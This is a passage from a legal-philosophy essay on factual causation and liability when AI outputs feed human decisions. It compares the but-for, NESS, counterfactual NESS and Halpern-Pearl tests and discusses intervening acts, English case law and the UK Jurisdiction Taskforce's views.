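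Law firms also differ in how they state the rule. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes a harm that "would have occurred in any event". This fits the three plants only if it means that the harm would have occurred with any one plant removed, because removing all three would have prevented it. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives a narrower version, which requires several wrongdoers and damage that would not have happened without their collective action.

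A requirement of several wrongdoers would exclude many cases involving AI outputs, because the other inputs to a decision are often innocent. For example, an employer may consider a wrong score alongside an honest reference and a genuine gap in someone's work history. The requirement also fits awkwardly with *Bonnington*, where the employer was the only wrongdoer and most of the dust was nobody's fault.

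The doctrine is also hard to apply to decisions because most are all or nothing. Mr Wardlaw had a disease that gets worse with more dust, but a claim is either denied or paid. An earlier Court of Appeal judgment had confined the doctrine to harms that grow with the dose, which would have ruled out most decisions. CMS's *Causation of indivisible diseases* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this limit in 2023 in *Holmes v Poeton*, a case about a worker who developed Parkinson's disease after exposure to a solvent. ICLR, which publishes the law reports, records that the employer still won its appeal. A claimant has to prove that the breach was in fact a cause of the injury. CMS expects the Supreme Court to revisit the question.

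Contributing to a harm is also different from raising the risk of it. In *Fairchild*, the House of Lords allowed claims by people with mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer, who could show only that each employer had materially increased their risk. It did so because scientists could not identify which exposure was responsible. Courts apply that exception narrowly. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reports a 2026 ruling in which claims over Covid infections in care homes failed partly because the claimants had presented evidence of risk as evidence of contribution. A claimant would face the same objection if she had figures showing that an AI system makes denials more common but no evidence connecting its output to her own denial.

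English courts also apply the but-for test first. According to LexisNexis's summary of the Court of Appeal's 2025 decision in *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira*, a court may turn to material contribution only if it cannot reach a but-for conclusion for either party.

### A score worth a tenth of the decision

"Substantial factor" also appears in AI legislation, including Colorado's 2024 law, so its meaning matters outside negligence. Suppose an employer scores candidates for promotion out of 100, with 40 points for an interview, 30 for a work sample, 20 for references, and 10 for an AI system's assessment of past projects. The pass mark is 70, and a manager signs each result. The system mixes up some project files and gives Amir and Beth 2 points each instead of the correct 8.

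| | Amir | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Points from interview, sample and references | 65 | 50 |
| AI points | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67, rejected | 52, rejected |
| Total with correct AI points | 73, promoted | 58, rejected |
| What the manager did | Looked only at the total | Read the assessment and gave "weak projects" as her reason |

If "substantial" means share of weight, the AI output is equally substantial for both candidates, because it carries a tenth of the marks for each. This share is easy to read from the marking scheme, but it can mislead. If every candidate's other marks fall between 62 and 66, the AI points determine who reaches 70. A manager who sees the AI points before the interview may also mark the interview lower, an effect the official weights would not capture.

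If "substantial" means able to change the result, the output was substantial for Amir but not for Beth. This is the but-for test with a correct output as the comparison case, so the word "substantial" adds nothing. An English court would not need material contribution either, because but-for causation can be worked out by arithmetic in both cases.

If it means actual use by the reviewer, the answers are reversed, because the manager relied on the assessment to reject Beth but never looked at it for Amir. Courts already ask a similar question about some human decisions. Lowy cites a Massachusetts case in which an investor could recover losses if reliance on a fraudulent statement was a substantial factor in the decision to buy or keep shares. Reliance is a sensible test there because the investor complains of being misled. The test works badly for Amir, who lost a promotion because of 6 missing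 points that the manager never saw.

Power to change the result is the best of these meanings for deciding who should pay for a lost promotion. Beth would not have been promoted even with the correct points, though she may still want "weak projects" removed from her file.

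## The NESS test and causal models

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test is a more definite procedure than asking whether something was a "substantial factor". Under this test, a disputed condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the result, and the other conditions in the set would not have been enough on their own.

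H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Richard Wright, an American law professor, named the test and developed it more fully in 1985. Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer, had reached much the same test in 1980 without knowing of Hart and Honoré's work (Wright and Puppe 2016, *Causation*).

"Necessary" has three senses here. Oxygen is strictly necessary for a house fire, because no house burns without it. A dropped match is strongly necessary for a particular fire if that fire would not have happened without the match, which is the but-for test. The match is weakly necessary if some set of actual conditions was enough for the fire only because the set included the match. NESS requires only weak necessity, so the match still qualifies even if a second match nearby could have started the fire.

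The philosopher John Mackie described a very similar idea in 1965, which he called an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a late form cannot get a claim denied by itself, but a late form combined with a bad payment history always does. The late form is then an INUS condition of denial. It is insufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of the combination because the payment history would not be enough without it. The combination is sufficient for denial but unnecessary, because the agency denies many claims for other reasons.

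Mackie and Wright used the idea for different purposes. According to Wright and Puppe, Mackie used INUS to describe general regularities, such as what leads to denials, but went back to the but-for test when he asked what caused a particular event. When either of two conditions would have been enough for the result, Mackie said the pair caused it and neither condition did. Wright applies weak necessity to the particular event, so each condition can be a cause.

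### Four inputs and eleven points

Suppose an agency's rules require a manager to deny any claim that reaches 11 points. One claim gets 6 points from an AI system's score, 6 from payment history, 4 from a caseworker's note and 1 from a late form. The total is 17, so the manager denies the claim.

| Input removed | Points left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI score (6) | 11 | Denied |
| Payment history (6) | 11 | Denied |
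| Caseworker's note (4) | 13 | Denied |
| Late form (1) | 16 | Denied |

None of the four inputs is a but-for cause, although the denial obviously came from the points.

To apply NESS, we look for sets of inputs that reach 11 but fall short if any member drops out. There are three:

- AI score and payment history: 6 + 6 = 12
- AI score, note and late form: 6 + 4 + 1 = 11
- Payment history, note and late form: 6 + 4 + 1 = 11

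Every input belongs to at least one of these sets, so all four are NESS causes. Even the late form qualifies, because the AI score and the note total only 10 points without it and 11 with it.

The example shows why many legal scholars prefer NESS to the but-for test, since NESS identifies four causes and the but-for test identifies none. NESS also counts each of three careless fraud checks as a cause when any two would have been enough for a denial, because each check is necessary to a sufficient pair. The third Restatement's rule for multiple sufficient causes, as usually read, would not help in the example, because no input reaches 11 alone. Wright and Puppe say that the Restatement's comments rely on NESS but the wording of its rule fails to capture it. Few courts know the test yet, but the US appeals court that decided *June v. Union Carbide* in 2009 accepted it and found that the claimants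 had not satisfied it.

The example also shows that NESS lets in trivial causes. It does not rank them, either. Each input appears in exactly two of the three sets, so counting sets gives the one-point form the same standing as the six-point AI score. (Their degrees of responsibility are equal too, at 1/2.)

The late form also affects which other inputs count as causes. If it had arrived on time, the total would have been 16. Removing either the AI score or the payment history would have left only 10, so both would have been but-for causes. The caseworker's note would no longer have been a cause on either test, because 6 + 4 is not enough and the two sixes are enough without it.

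Wright answers that a trivial cause is still a cause, and that courts can exclude it when they consider legal cause. A rule that stops at factual cause has no later stage for excluding trivial causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when one factor was sufficient by itself and others were neither sufficient nor necessary, courts always impose liability for the large factor but only sometimes for the small ones.

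Some critics object that using a set like {payment history, note, late form} means pretending that the AI score did not exist. Wright and Puppe reply that leaving a condition out of a set is different from assuming it was absent. The AI score remains part of the situation, and we still have to check that it did not stop the conditions in the set from working. Here it did not, because points can only be added.

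Wright and Puppe disagree about whether a condition that was already enough for the outcome can be redescribed as a weaker one. Suppose another claim has an AI score of 12 and a late form worth 1. The score alone is enough for a denial, so the form does not seem to belong to any set that needs it. Wright would still count the form as a cause, because the score was at least 10, and a score of at least 10 needs one more point to guarantee a denial. Puppe refuses to redescribe the score as "at least 10" because the actual score of 12 was already enough.

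Halpern applies a different solution to an example of Wright's. One factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. Halpern argues that whether the 13 units were a cause depends on what the first factory could have done. If it could only press a switch that released all 15 units or none, the 13 units were not a cause. If it could have released 4 units, the 13 units were a cause, because 4 and 13 together would have caused the injury while 4 alone would not.

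On this approach, the late form is a cause if the AI system can give any whole number from 0 to 12, but not if it can give only 0 or 12. Anyone can check the scoring rules to see which is the case, but it is odd that whether a late form is a cause should depend on how finely the agency grades something else.

### What "sufficient" means

The agency's rules specify exactly which points are enough for a denial. Most events have no such list, and Halpern objects that NESS has no definition of what makes a set of conditions "sufficient".

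His example, adapted from Wright, is a case of preemption, in which one condition brings about the result before another that would have been enough can take effect. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The shot, not the poison, caused her death. But the set {Claire poisoned the tea, Pamela drank it} looks sufficient for death, and it would not be sufficient without the poisoning, so under NESS Claire's act seems to be a cause.

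Wright replies that the set lacks the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. She was not, so in his view the set was never complete. Halpern thinks the set was sufficient without that condition, because either Pamela was alive when the poison took effect and it killed her, or she was already dead. He also doubts that Wright could add only that condition. The set might also have to include Pamela's lack of immunity to the poison and the absence of an antidote, and it is then hard to say what else it must include.

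Wright answers by distinguishing causal sufficiency from merely lawful sufficiency. A set of conditions is lawfully sufficient if, given the laws of nature, the result must follow. It is causally sufficient only if it fulfils every condition of a causal law that leads to the result. Wright and Puppe describe a woman who drinks a lethal dose of poison with no antidote, after which someone beheads her with an axe. The dose guaranteed her death within hours, but she died of bleeding before the process of death by poisoning was complete.

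Causal laws also run in one direction, from cause to effect. We can deduce from the agency's denial letter that the claim had at least 11 points, but the letter did not cause the claim to have those points.

This distinction gives the right answer about the axe. It is less helpful when nobody knows which process ran to its end, because finding the cause consists mostly of finding that out. Some critics have called Wright's account circular for this reason, but he denies that it is. Halpern also objects that Wright defines neither "causal law" nor what makes a causal law relevant.

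Halpern's remedy is to write the laws down in a causal model. A causal model is a list of variables, the values that each can take, and equations that give the value of each variable from the others. For the points example, let A be the AI score, P the payment history, N the note, L the late form and D the denial. The equation is:

D = 1 if A + P + N + L ≥ 11, and otherwise D = 0.

The equation works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program: changing A can change D, but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened without the AI score, we set A to 0, leave the other equations alone and calculate D again.

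Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, used such models to build his own version of NESS. His main change is to require that a set be strongly sufficient, meaning that it stays sufficient whatever other actual facts we add to it. In the tea example, one actual fact is that Pamela did not both survive until the poison took effect and then die. Once we add that fact, the poisoning no longer guarantees her death, so it is not strongly sufficient and is ruled out. The test can use that fact only if the model includes a variable for it.

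Halpern found a problem with his own test, which required a cause to be sufficient for its effect in all circumstances. Suppose Mr. B wins an election that officials would have called off in bad weather. No set of votes would have made him win in all weather, so under the test his victory has no cause. Halpern therefore weakened the test to require sufficiency only across a range of circumstances, which someone has to choose.

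### Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that Wright need not have been so sceptical of causal models. Pearl, the computer scientist who developed their use for this purpose, also thought that merely logical sufficiency was inadequate, and his equations do much the same job as Wright's causal laws. Beckers builds a definition from them in four steps:

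1. **Sufficiency.** A set of values is sufficient for a result if the equation for that result gives it whatever values the other variables take.
2. **Direct NESS cause.** A condition directly causes a result if it and some other actual conditions are together sufficient for the result, and those other conditions are not sufficient without it.
3. **NESS cause.** A condition causes a result if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other. The variables in between are the path.
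4. **Counterfactual NESS cause.** A condition must be a NESS cause of the result along some path, and it must have had an alternative that would not have NESS-caused the same result along that path or any part of it.

All four inputs in the points example pass the NESS test. The late form, for example, guarantees a denial when combined with the AI score and the note, but the score and the note don't guarantee one by themselves. The alternative, a form that arrives on time, adds no points and would not have helped to cause a denial by any path.

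The fourth step mentions paths because of cases like this one. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot kills the victim directly. Not firing would also have caused the death, by making the supervisor shoot. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens compared only the results, so it did not count the trainee's shot as a cause. The new definition counts it because not firing would have caused the death through the supervisor, who was not on the path from the trainee's shot to the death.

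Beckers also uses the story to criticise Halpern's version of NESS for missing a but-for cause, which a test meant to improve on but-for should not do. If the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor fires, her shot passes the but-for test, because the victim would have lived without it. Halpern's version does not count her shot as a cause, because the victim was going to die whichever of them fired, so the set was already sufficient before her shot was added.

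Beckers's own definition can give strange answers when an AI system sorts files. Suppose the system sends a claim to a senior clerk, who denies it because the policy has lapsed. A junior clerk would have denied it for the same reason. If the model includes a variable for the junior clerk's denial, the alternative of sending the claim to the junior clerk leads to denial along a different path, so the sorting counts as a cause. If the modeller leaves out the junior clerk and writes that any claim not sent to the senior clerk is denied, the alternative leads directly to the denial. Beckers treats a direct route as part of every path, so the sorting no longer counts as a cause.

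The two models describe the same office. Surely the sorting determined who signed the denial but did not cause the woman to lose her claim, and a definition should not need a particular choice of variables to reach that conclusion. Halpern regards this dependence on a model as an advantage. In his view, people who disagree about causes often disagree about which model best describes the situation, and a formal definition makes that disagreement explicit. That is true of many disputes, but here the modeller might not notice that there was a choice of models.

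### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the basic idea of the but-for test, but they allowed other facts to be changed first. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started a forest fire, removing the lightning makes no difference. If we first imagine the arsonist did not drop the match, the lightning does make a difference, so it counts as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl published versions of their definition of actual causation in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern published a third in 2015, as *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) recounts. The table gives the 2005 version. X = x is the possible cause, φ is the result, M is the model, and u stands for the background facts treated as given. ⊨ means "it is true in this model that", ¬ means "not", and ← means "set to". Z contains the variables on the route from X to the result, with actual values z*, and W contains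 the rest.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| AC1 | The possible cause and the result both happened. | (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ |
| AC2(a) | With X changed to x′ and the side variables set to w, the result does not happen. | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ |
| AC2(b) | With X back at x, the result happens, even if only some of the side variables take the values w, and even if we hold any variables on the route at their actual values. | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for all W′ ⊆ W and Z′ ⊆ Z |
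| AC3 | X contains nothing superfluous. | No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2 |

The AI score in the points example satisfies all three conditions. AC1 holds because the score was 6 and the manager denied the claim. AC2(a) holds because setting both the payment history and the AI score to 0 leaves 5 points, and the manager then pays. AC2(b) holds because, when the AI score is restored to 6, the total is 11 if the payment history stays at 0 and 17 if it returns to 6, and the manager denies the claim either way. AC3 holds because the AI score is a single condition. The other three inputs pass in the same way.

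The 2015 version gives a different answer. It drops AC2(b) and allows us to hold other variables only at their actual values, so that AC2 becomes:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ, where w* are the actual values of W.

We can no longer imagine the payment history at 0 while we test the AI score. With the other three inputs at their actual values, changing the AI score alone leaves 11 points, so the AI score is not a cause by itself. Changing both inputs in any of five pairs can bring the total below 11: the AI score with any of the other three inputs, and the payment history with either the note or the late form. Each of these pairs is a cause, and the AI score is only part of a cause.

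*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) accepts this consequence, noting that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the two earlier versions. A lawyer who hears that an AI score "is not a cause" under the Halpern-Pearl definition should therefore ask which version the expert used. The 2005 version is closer to ordinary speech, and Halpern's account of degree of responsibility builds on it.

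The 2015 result resembles Mackie's view that the pair caused the event and neither member did. Wright and Puppe object to grouping conditions this way because an irrelevant condition could count as part of a cause just by being grouped with a real one. AC3 prevents this by requiring the group to be minimal. A group containing the AI score, the payment history and the colour of the envelope is not minimal, because the score and the history meet the definition's other requirements without the colour.

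Equations alone are still not always enough to identify a cause. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival. But the equations have the same form as those for the forest fire. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, just as the forest burns if lightning strikes or the arsonist drops a match. Any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the two cases alike.

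Halpern therefore adds a ranking of how normal each possible situation is. To show that something was a cause, we may consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee, so we cannot consider the case where the coffee is poisoned, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

This could sometimes rule out the late form as a cause too. To show that it was a cause, we have to imagine that it arrived on time. If nearly all the agency's claimants send their forms late, an on-time form is less normal than a late one, so the late form may not count as a cause. It still counts if late forms are rare. But the ranking makes the definition easier to manipulate. Halpern admits that a modeller can defeat any claim of causation by choosing a suitable ranking, though he thinks statistics, legal standards and accepted conventions can limit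 the choice.

### The score that confirmed a decision

We can now apply these tests to the confirming case, in which the insurer's clerk has two reasons to deny the claim, the missing form and the score of 78, and either would have been enough for her.

Suppose first that she had settled on denial because of the form before she read the score. This is preemption, like the shot and the poison. The missing form brought the denial about, and the score arrived too late to do anything. We can write it as a model in which every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

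- F: she finds that the form is missing.
- A: the score recommends denial.
- S: she settles on denial because of the form. S = F.
- T: the score moves her to deny. T = 1 only if A = 1 and S = 0.
- D: she denies the claim. D = 1 if S = 1 or T = 1.

The actual values are 1 for F, A, S and D, and 0 for T. To show that the score is a cause under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, we would imagine that she never noticed the missing form. Her decision would then depend on the score, which satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) also lets us hold T at its actual value, which is 0 because the score did not move her. With F and T both at 0, she pays the claim even though the score still recommends denial, so the score fails AC2(b) and does not count as a cause.

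Now suppose she read the score while she was still deciding, and she acted for both reasons. This is overdetermination, like two fires that merge. The equation for T becomes T = A, so T is 1.

| Test | She had already settled on denial | Both reasons moved her |
|---|---|---|
| But-for, compared with no score | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS | Not a cause | Cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | Not a cause | Cause |
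| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Not a cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | Not a cause, or part of one | Part of a cause, with the missing form |

The but-for test gives the same result in both situations, since without the score she denies the claim in each. The other tests can distinguish the situations, but only because the model includes T. If it contained only F, A and D, the form and the score would play identical roles, and the tests would give the same result for each of them in both situations. Halpern concludes more generally that a model can show which of two possible causes acted only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which one did. He compares such a variable to evidence in a murder trial where two people fired at the victim from different sides, and the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal.

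Whether the decision was "settled" also depends on the alternative considered, because a clerk who would have denied the claim with no score might still have paid it after a surprisingly low one. The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only one alternative value of the score that changes the result. The score of 78 is therefore a cause if the model allows a low score, but not if the only alternative is no score. The modeler still has to choose a comparison case, by choosing which values to include in the model.

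In Wright and Puppe's view, causation holds between particular properties of events. The property of the score that mattered was that it was not low. A claimant who complains that careless data turned a low score into a high one can therefore point to the property that kept the clerk from looking again. The view does not help a claimant who complains that the insurer used a scoring system at all, because a blank screen would have had the same property.

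The remaining question is whether anything in the clerk's mind shows which reason led to her decision, as the side on which the bullet entered does in the shooting case. The log is sometimes enough to tell. If she opened the score only after signing, it played no part in her decision. If she opened the score before the file, she cannot have decided because of the missing form before seeing the score. It is much harder to tell if she read the file at 10.00, saw the score at 10.05 and signed at 10.14.

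Wright and Puppe disagree about whether to treat human decisions as subject to causal laws. Wright thinks that mental processes are physical and follow causal laws, though these are complicated and poorly understood. On that view, there is a fact about what moved the clerk even if nobody can discover it. Puppe thinks that treating decisions as subject to causal laws conflicts with free will, and that lawyers should not assume psychological laws that nobody can prove. For her, causing a person's decision means giving that person a reason they accept, even if they have other reasons too.

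They reach the same result in practice. Wright and Puppe say that information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in the decision's favour. This is much easier to apply than searching for sufficient sets, which they concede is often difficult when a person had many reasons. But the clerk might have welcomed the score, and quoted it in her letter, only after she had made up her mind. The score was a cause of her decision only if she counted it in the decision's favour before then.

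People may not finish making a decision at any definite moment. The clerk might have been fairly sure at 10.00 and surer at 10.05. In that case the model's yes-or-no variable S may have no correct value, and no log or testimony could supply one. Overdetermination then seems the better description, because the score added to her reasons before she acted on them. An insurer that says the score came too late is claiming that she had finished deciding by 10.05, and it is fair to expect some evidence of that. The insurer could collect such evidence in future by having clerks record a decision before the score appears.

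## When a person's own choice follows the advice

Suppose we know from the log that the insurer's clerk was undecided, opened the score of 78, counted it in favour of denial and signed. The company that built the scoring system can still answer that nobody made her follow the score. She could have phoned the woman's old employer or paid the claim, and she chose not to.

Courts usually treat the effect of a person's own choice as a question of legal cause. A later human act may stop an earlier cause from counting as the legal cause. Such an act is called an intervening act, and the builder would say the clerk's decision was one. A stronger claim is that advice never causes a free decision at all.

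### The argument from voluntary acts

The stronger claim rests on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. The clerk's decision was voluntary and informed.
2. A voluntary, informed act is a new beginning. Later events can be its effects, but it is not the effect of anything earlier.
3. Advice only supplies a reason, and a person can always decline to act on a reason.
4. So the score did not cause the denial.
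5. People are responsible only for harms that they cause.
6. So responsibility for the woman's lost money stops with the clerk.

(The insurer would still answer for its clerk through vicarious liability, so the builder is the one who gains most from the argument.)

It has some appeal because it treats the clerk as someone who makes up her own mind, and it keeps liability from spreading to everyone who supplied a fact. Few people think the publisher of a street map should pay for a burglary because the burglar used the map to find the house.

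But was the clerk's decision informed? She thought the wages in the record were the woman's, and they belonged to somebody else. A person acting on a false belief that the output gave her is a poor example of an informed actor. So the argument is weakest where the output was wrong and the reviewer trusted it, which is the situation that most often leads to a complaint. It is stronger where the output was accurate, or where the reviewer knew what was wrong with it and went ahead anyway. (Reviewers who sign without really choosing are a separate problem.)

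### Hart and Honoré on inducing another person to act

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hart and Honoré. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in three steps. First, a cause must at least be a necessary condition of its effect, or perhaps a NESS condition. Second, of the conditions that meet this requirement, only free, informed, voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences qualify as causes, and the rest are background. Third, such an act or coincidence causes a result only if no other voluntary act or abnormal coincidence comes between it and the result. If the clerk's denial was fully voluntary, the score is therefore a background condition, like the electricity that powered her screen.

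In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré gave a separate account of how one person gets another to act through a threat, a bribe, a lie or advice. They did not conclude that responsibility always stops with the last person to act. In these cases, the second person understands what the first has said or done, acts at least partly because of the first person's words, and forms the intention to act only afterwards. The first person intends the second to do the act, unless he was merely giving advice.

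The clerk's denial fits this description well. She understood the score, it was part of her reason, and she decided to deny the claim only after she saw it. If she had already decided to deny the claim because of the missing form, the score would not have induced her decision. The NESS test gives the same result.

Hart and Honoré thought that this relation differs from ordinary causation because it doesn't depend on a general law. We can say that the clerk denied the claim because of the score without believing that clerks who see a 78 always deny the claim. Courts also attach liability to this relation. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), one theatre manager persuaded an opera singer to break her contract with another, and the court held that the first manager could be liable even though the singer made her own choice.

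On their account, the score may not have "caused" the denial in the strict sense, but the clerk is not necessarily the only one responsible. Their account leaves open who the adviser was, because they were writing about two people. Here, the builder of the system never saw the woman's file, and the insurer, which loaded the wrong wages, did not write the scoring rules. Nobody has to prove that the builder or the insurer wanted the claim denied, since an adviser can induce a decision without caring how it comes out.

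### Davidson and Moore

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that reasons are causes. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the clerk believes that the woman hid her wages, and also knows that the clerk's manager likes to see a high denial rate. Either would be a reason to deny the claim. If the clerk denied it because of the wages and not because of the manager, something must make that explanation true, and Davidson argued that the best candidate is that the belief about the wages caused the clerk to act.

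Davidson argued that we often know what caused something without knowing the relevant law. Anyone who sees a rock smash a window knows why the window broke, though hardly anyone could say exactly which blows break which windows. So even if causes need laws, advice could cause a person's decision without our knowing a law that predicts it.

Davidson's causes are beliefs and desires in the clerk's head, and the score is on her screen. But she held the belief because she saw the score, so the score caused her decision by way of the belief. (The route matters. If a red fraud warning startled her into hitting the wrong key, it would have caused the denial without giving her any reason for it.)

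This seems to me right about factual cause, as it would to most lawyers who have ever sued over bad advice.

 

Someone who believes in new beginnings can accept all of this but reply that a cause of this kind leaves responsibility with the person who chose. The dispute then shifts from what caused the denial to who should answer for it.

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, criticised the doctrine of intervening causes at length in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). His objection is roughly a dilemma. If free choices have no causes, then nothing caused the clerk's choice, not even her training or the missing form, which is hard to believe. If they do have causes, then a choice does not break the causal chain from earlier events to the outcome merely by being a choice.

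The Kentucky case *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910) shows how odd the doctrine can look. Petrol escaped from a railway's tank car, and a man struck a match and set it off. The court held that the railway could be liable if he was carelessly lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start a fire. His guilt may be a good reason to make him pay first, but the petrol contributed to the harm in the same way whatever he intended.

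Moore thinks causation comes in degrees and fades as more events come between a cause and its effect. The encyclopedia criticizes Hart and Honoré's account on this point because it allows for sudden breaks but not gradual fading. When a clerk signs nine minutes after seeing a score, the score's causal influence has little time to fade.

Moore's criticism undermines the claim that choices cut causal chains, but it leaves room for a rule of fairness under which a person who deliberately does harm is held responsible before a person who only made it possible. The conditions the encyclopedia draws from Anglo-American cases, all of which a later actor must meet to break the chain, look much more like that rule than like the claim Moore criticizes.

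| Condition | A clerk who trusts a wrong score | A gunman who plans an attack with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts later, in a way that matters to the harm | Yes | Yes |
| Has a motive that the defendant did not supply | No, the score gave her the reason | Yes, unless the chatbot encouraged him |
| Is highly culpable, usually by intending the harm | No, she is careless at most | Yes |
| Is in control of his or her body | Yes | Yes |
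| Is free of threats, necessity and legal duty | Usually, though rules may bind her | Usually |
| Is a responsible agent | Yes | Usually |

The clerk does not meet two of the conditions, so the builder's answer should normally fail. It might still succeed in England, where carelessness has occasionally been enough to break the chain of causation. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a driver caused a crash in a tunnel, and a police inspector then sent an officer back through it against the traffic. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's negligence broke the chain between the driver and the officer's injuries.

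### One reason among several

Advice can cause a free decision. English courts have accepted this for centuries by letting people sue over lies that persuaded them to part with money. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors invited loans, saying they would spend the money on buildings, horses and vans and on developing the business, when they really wanted it for pressing debts. Mr Edgington lent £1,500. He also believed, through his own mistake, that the loan gave him a charge over the company's property, and he admitted that he would not have lent without that belief. The Court of Appeal still held the directors liable, because their false statement only had to be one of his reasons for lending.

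The case is consistent with the but-for test, because both beliefs may have been necessary. Someone who needs two reasons to lend will not lend if either is missing.

*Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002) concerned a bank that paid out on shipping documents with a false date. The bank also believed, wrongly, that it could recover the money from another bank. The House of Lords held that this mistake did not matter, because the bank would not have paid if it had known about the date. The court also refused to reduce the damages for the bank's own fault, because such fault is not a defense to deceit.

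A person can even rely on a statement without believing it. In *Hayward v Zurich Insurance* (2016), an insurer suspected that an injured worker was exaggerating, but it settled his claim because a judge might have believed him. When neighbours later revealed that he had recovered long before the settlement, the Supreme Court let the insurer set the settlement aside. Similarly, a clerk who doubts a score of 78 may still deny the claim because her manager will want to know why she ignored the score. The score has then influenced her decision even though it didn't convince her.

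English courts require stronger proof of causation when a false statement was not fraudulent. In *Assicurazioni Generali v Arab Insurance Group* (2002), the Court of Appeal required a reinsurer to show at least that it would not have agreed to the same terms without the misrepresentation or non-disclosure. Most wrong AI outputs will fall under this rule. Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a chatbot's false statement could support a claim in deceit only if the developer or user intended the falsehood, or was reckless about it, and intended someone to believe it. A company that carelessly loads the wrong wages does not meet these conditions.

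The statement must also be attributable to a person or company. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of anyone. A company could be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it or adopts the chatbot's output.

None of this gives the woman a claim in misrepresentation, because the score misled the clerk, not her. She would have to sue in negligence or on her policy. But the cases show that one person's words can be among the causes of another person's free choice.

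### The Taskforce on misuse, autonomy and careless users

On misuse, the Taskforce's position is close to Hart and Honoré's. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce draws a comparison with a knife manufacturer, who surely knows that some buyers will hurt people but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's two exceptions, which apply if the AI was "obviously dangerous" or if the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be for an exception to apply.

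The exception for preventable misuse has a parallel in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), where a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took her jewellery. The thief acted deliberately, but the court still held the decorator liable because he should have locked the door to guard against theft. The scope of the exception therefore depends on how much misuse courts expect developers to prevent.

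The Taskforce generally expects a developer or deployer to be responsible for a system that acts autonomously, and Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares such a system to a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain of causation, even if the act is deliberate and voluntary, because a child has only limited autonomy. The comparison is useful for the link between the developer and the output, but it does not cover the link between the output and an adult clerk who is free to ignore it.

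The Taskforce's example about medical scans is closer to the clerk's position. According to Mandagere, a developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The Taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which a breast implant ruptured and the manufacturer had not properly warned surgeons of the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada did not make the patient prove that her surgeon would have passed a warning on. The surgeon's involvement did not protect the manufacturer, and a reviewer's involvement seems a poor reason to protect a developer when the reviewer cannot see the error in an output.

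The Taskforce also considers people who harm themselves by following an output. In an example that Mishcon de Reya recounts, someone uses AI to plan a driving route and follows it despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages for contributory negligence, which is the driver's own share of the fault. If the driver's losses are £50,000 and the court puts that share at 40%, the driver gets £30,000.

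Under the voluntary-act argument, the driver would recover nothing, because the driver chose the route freely and with the relevant information. Yet the Taskforce, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, says the defense "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm". A reduction makes sense only if the AI's route was still a cause of the injury. The driver must first show that somebody was at fault for the route.

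Enyo Law adds that courts are less likely to find contributory negligence in a private user than in a commercial one. Only the harmed person's own fault counts as contributory negligence. Even if the clerk should have checked the wages, the woman can recover just as much from a builder who is also liable. The builder would have to seek a contribution from the insurer.

### Suits over chatbot users who harmed others

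In the United States, plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over what people did after using its chatbot, ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from October alone, though not all of these are about violence or self-harm.

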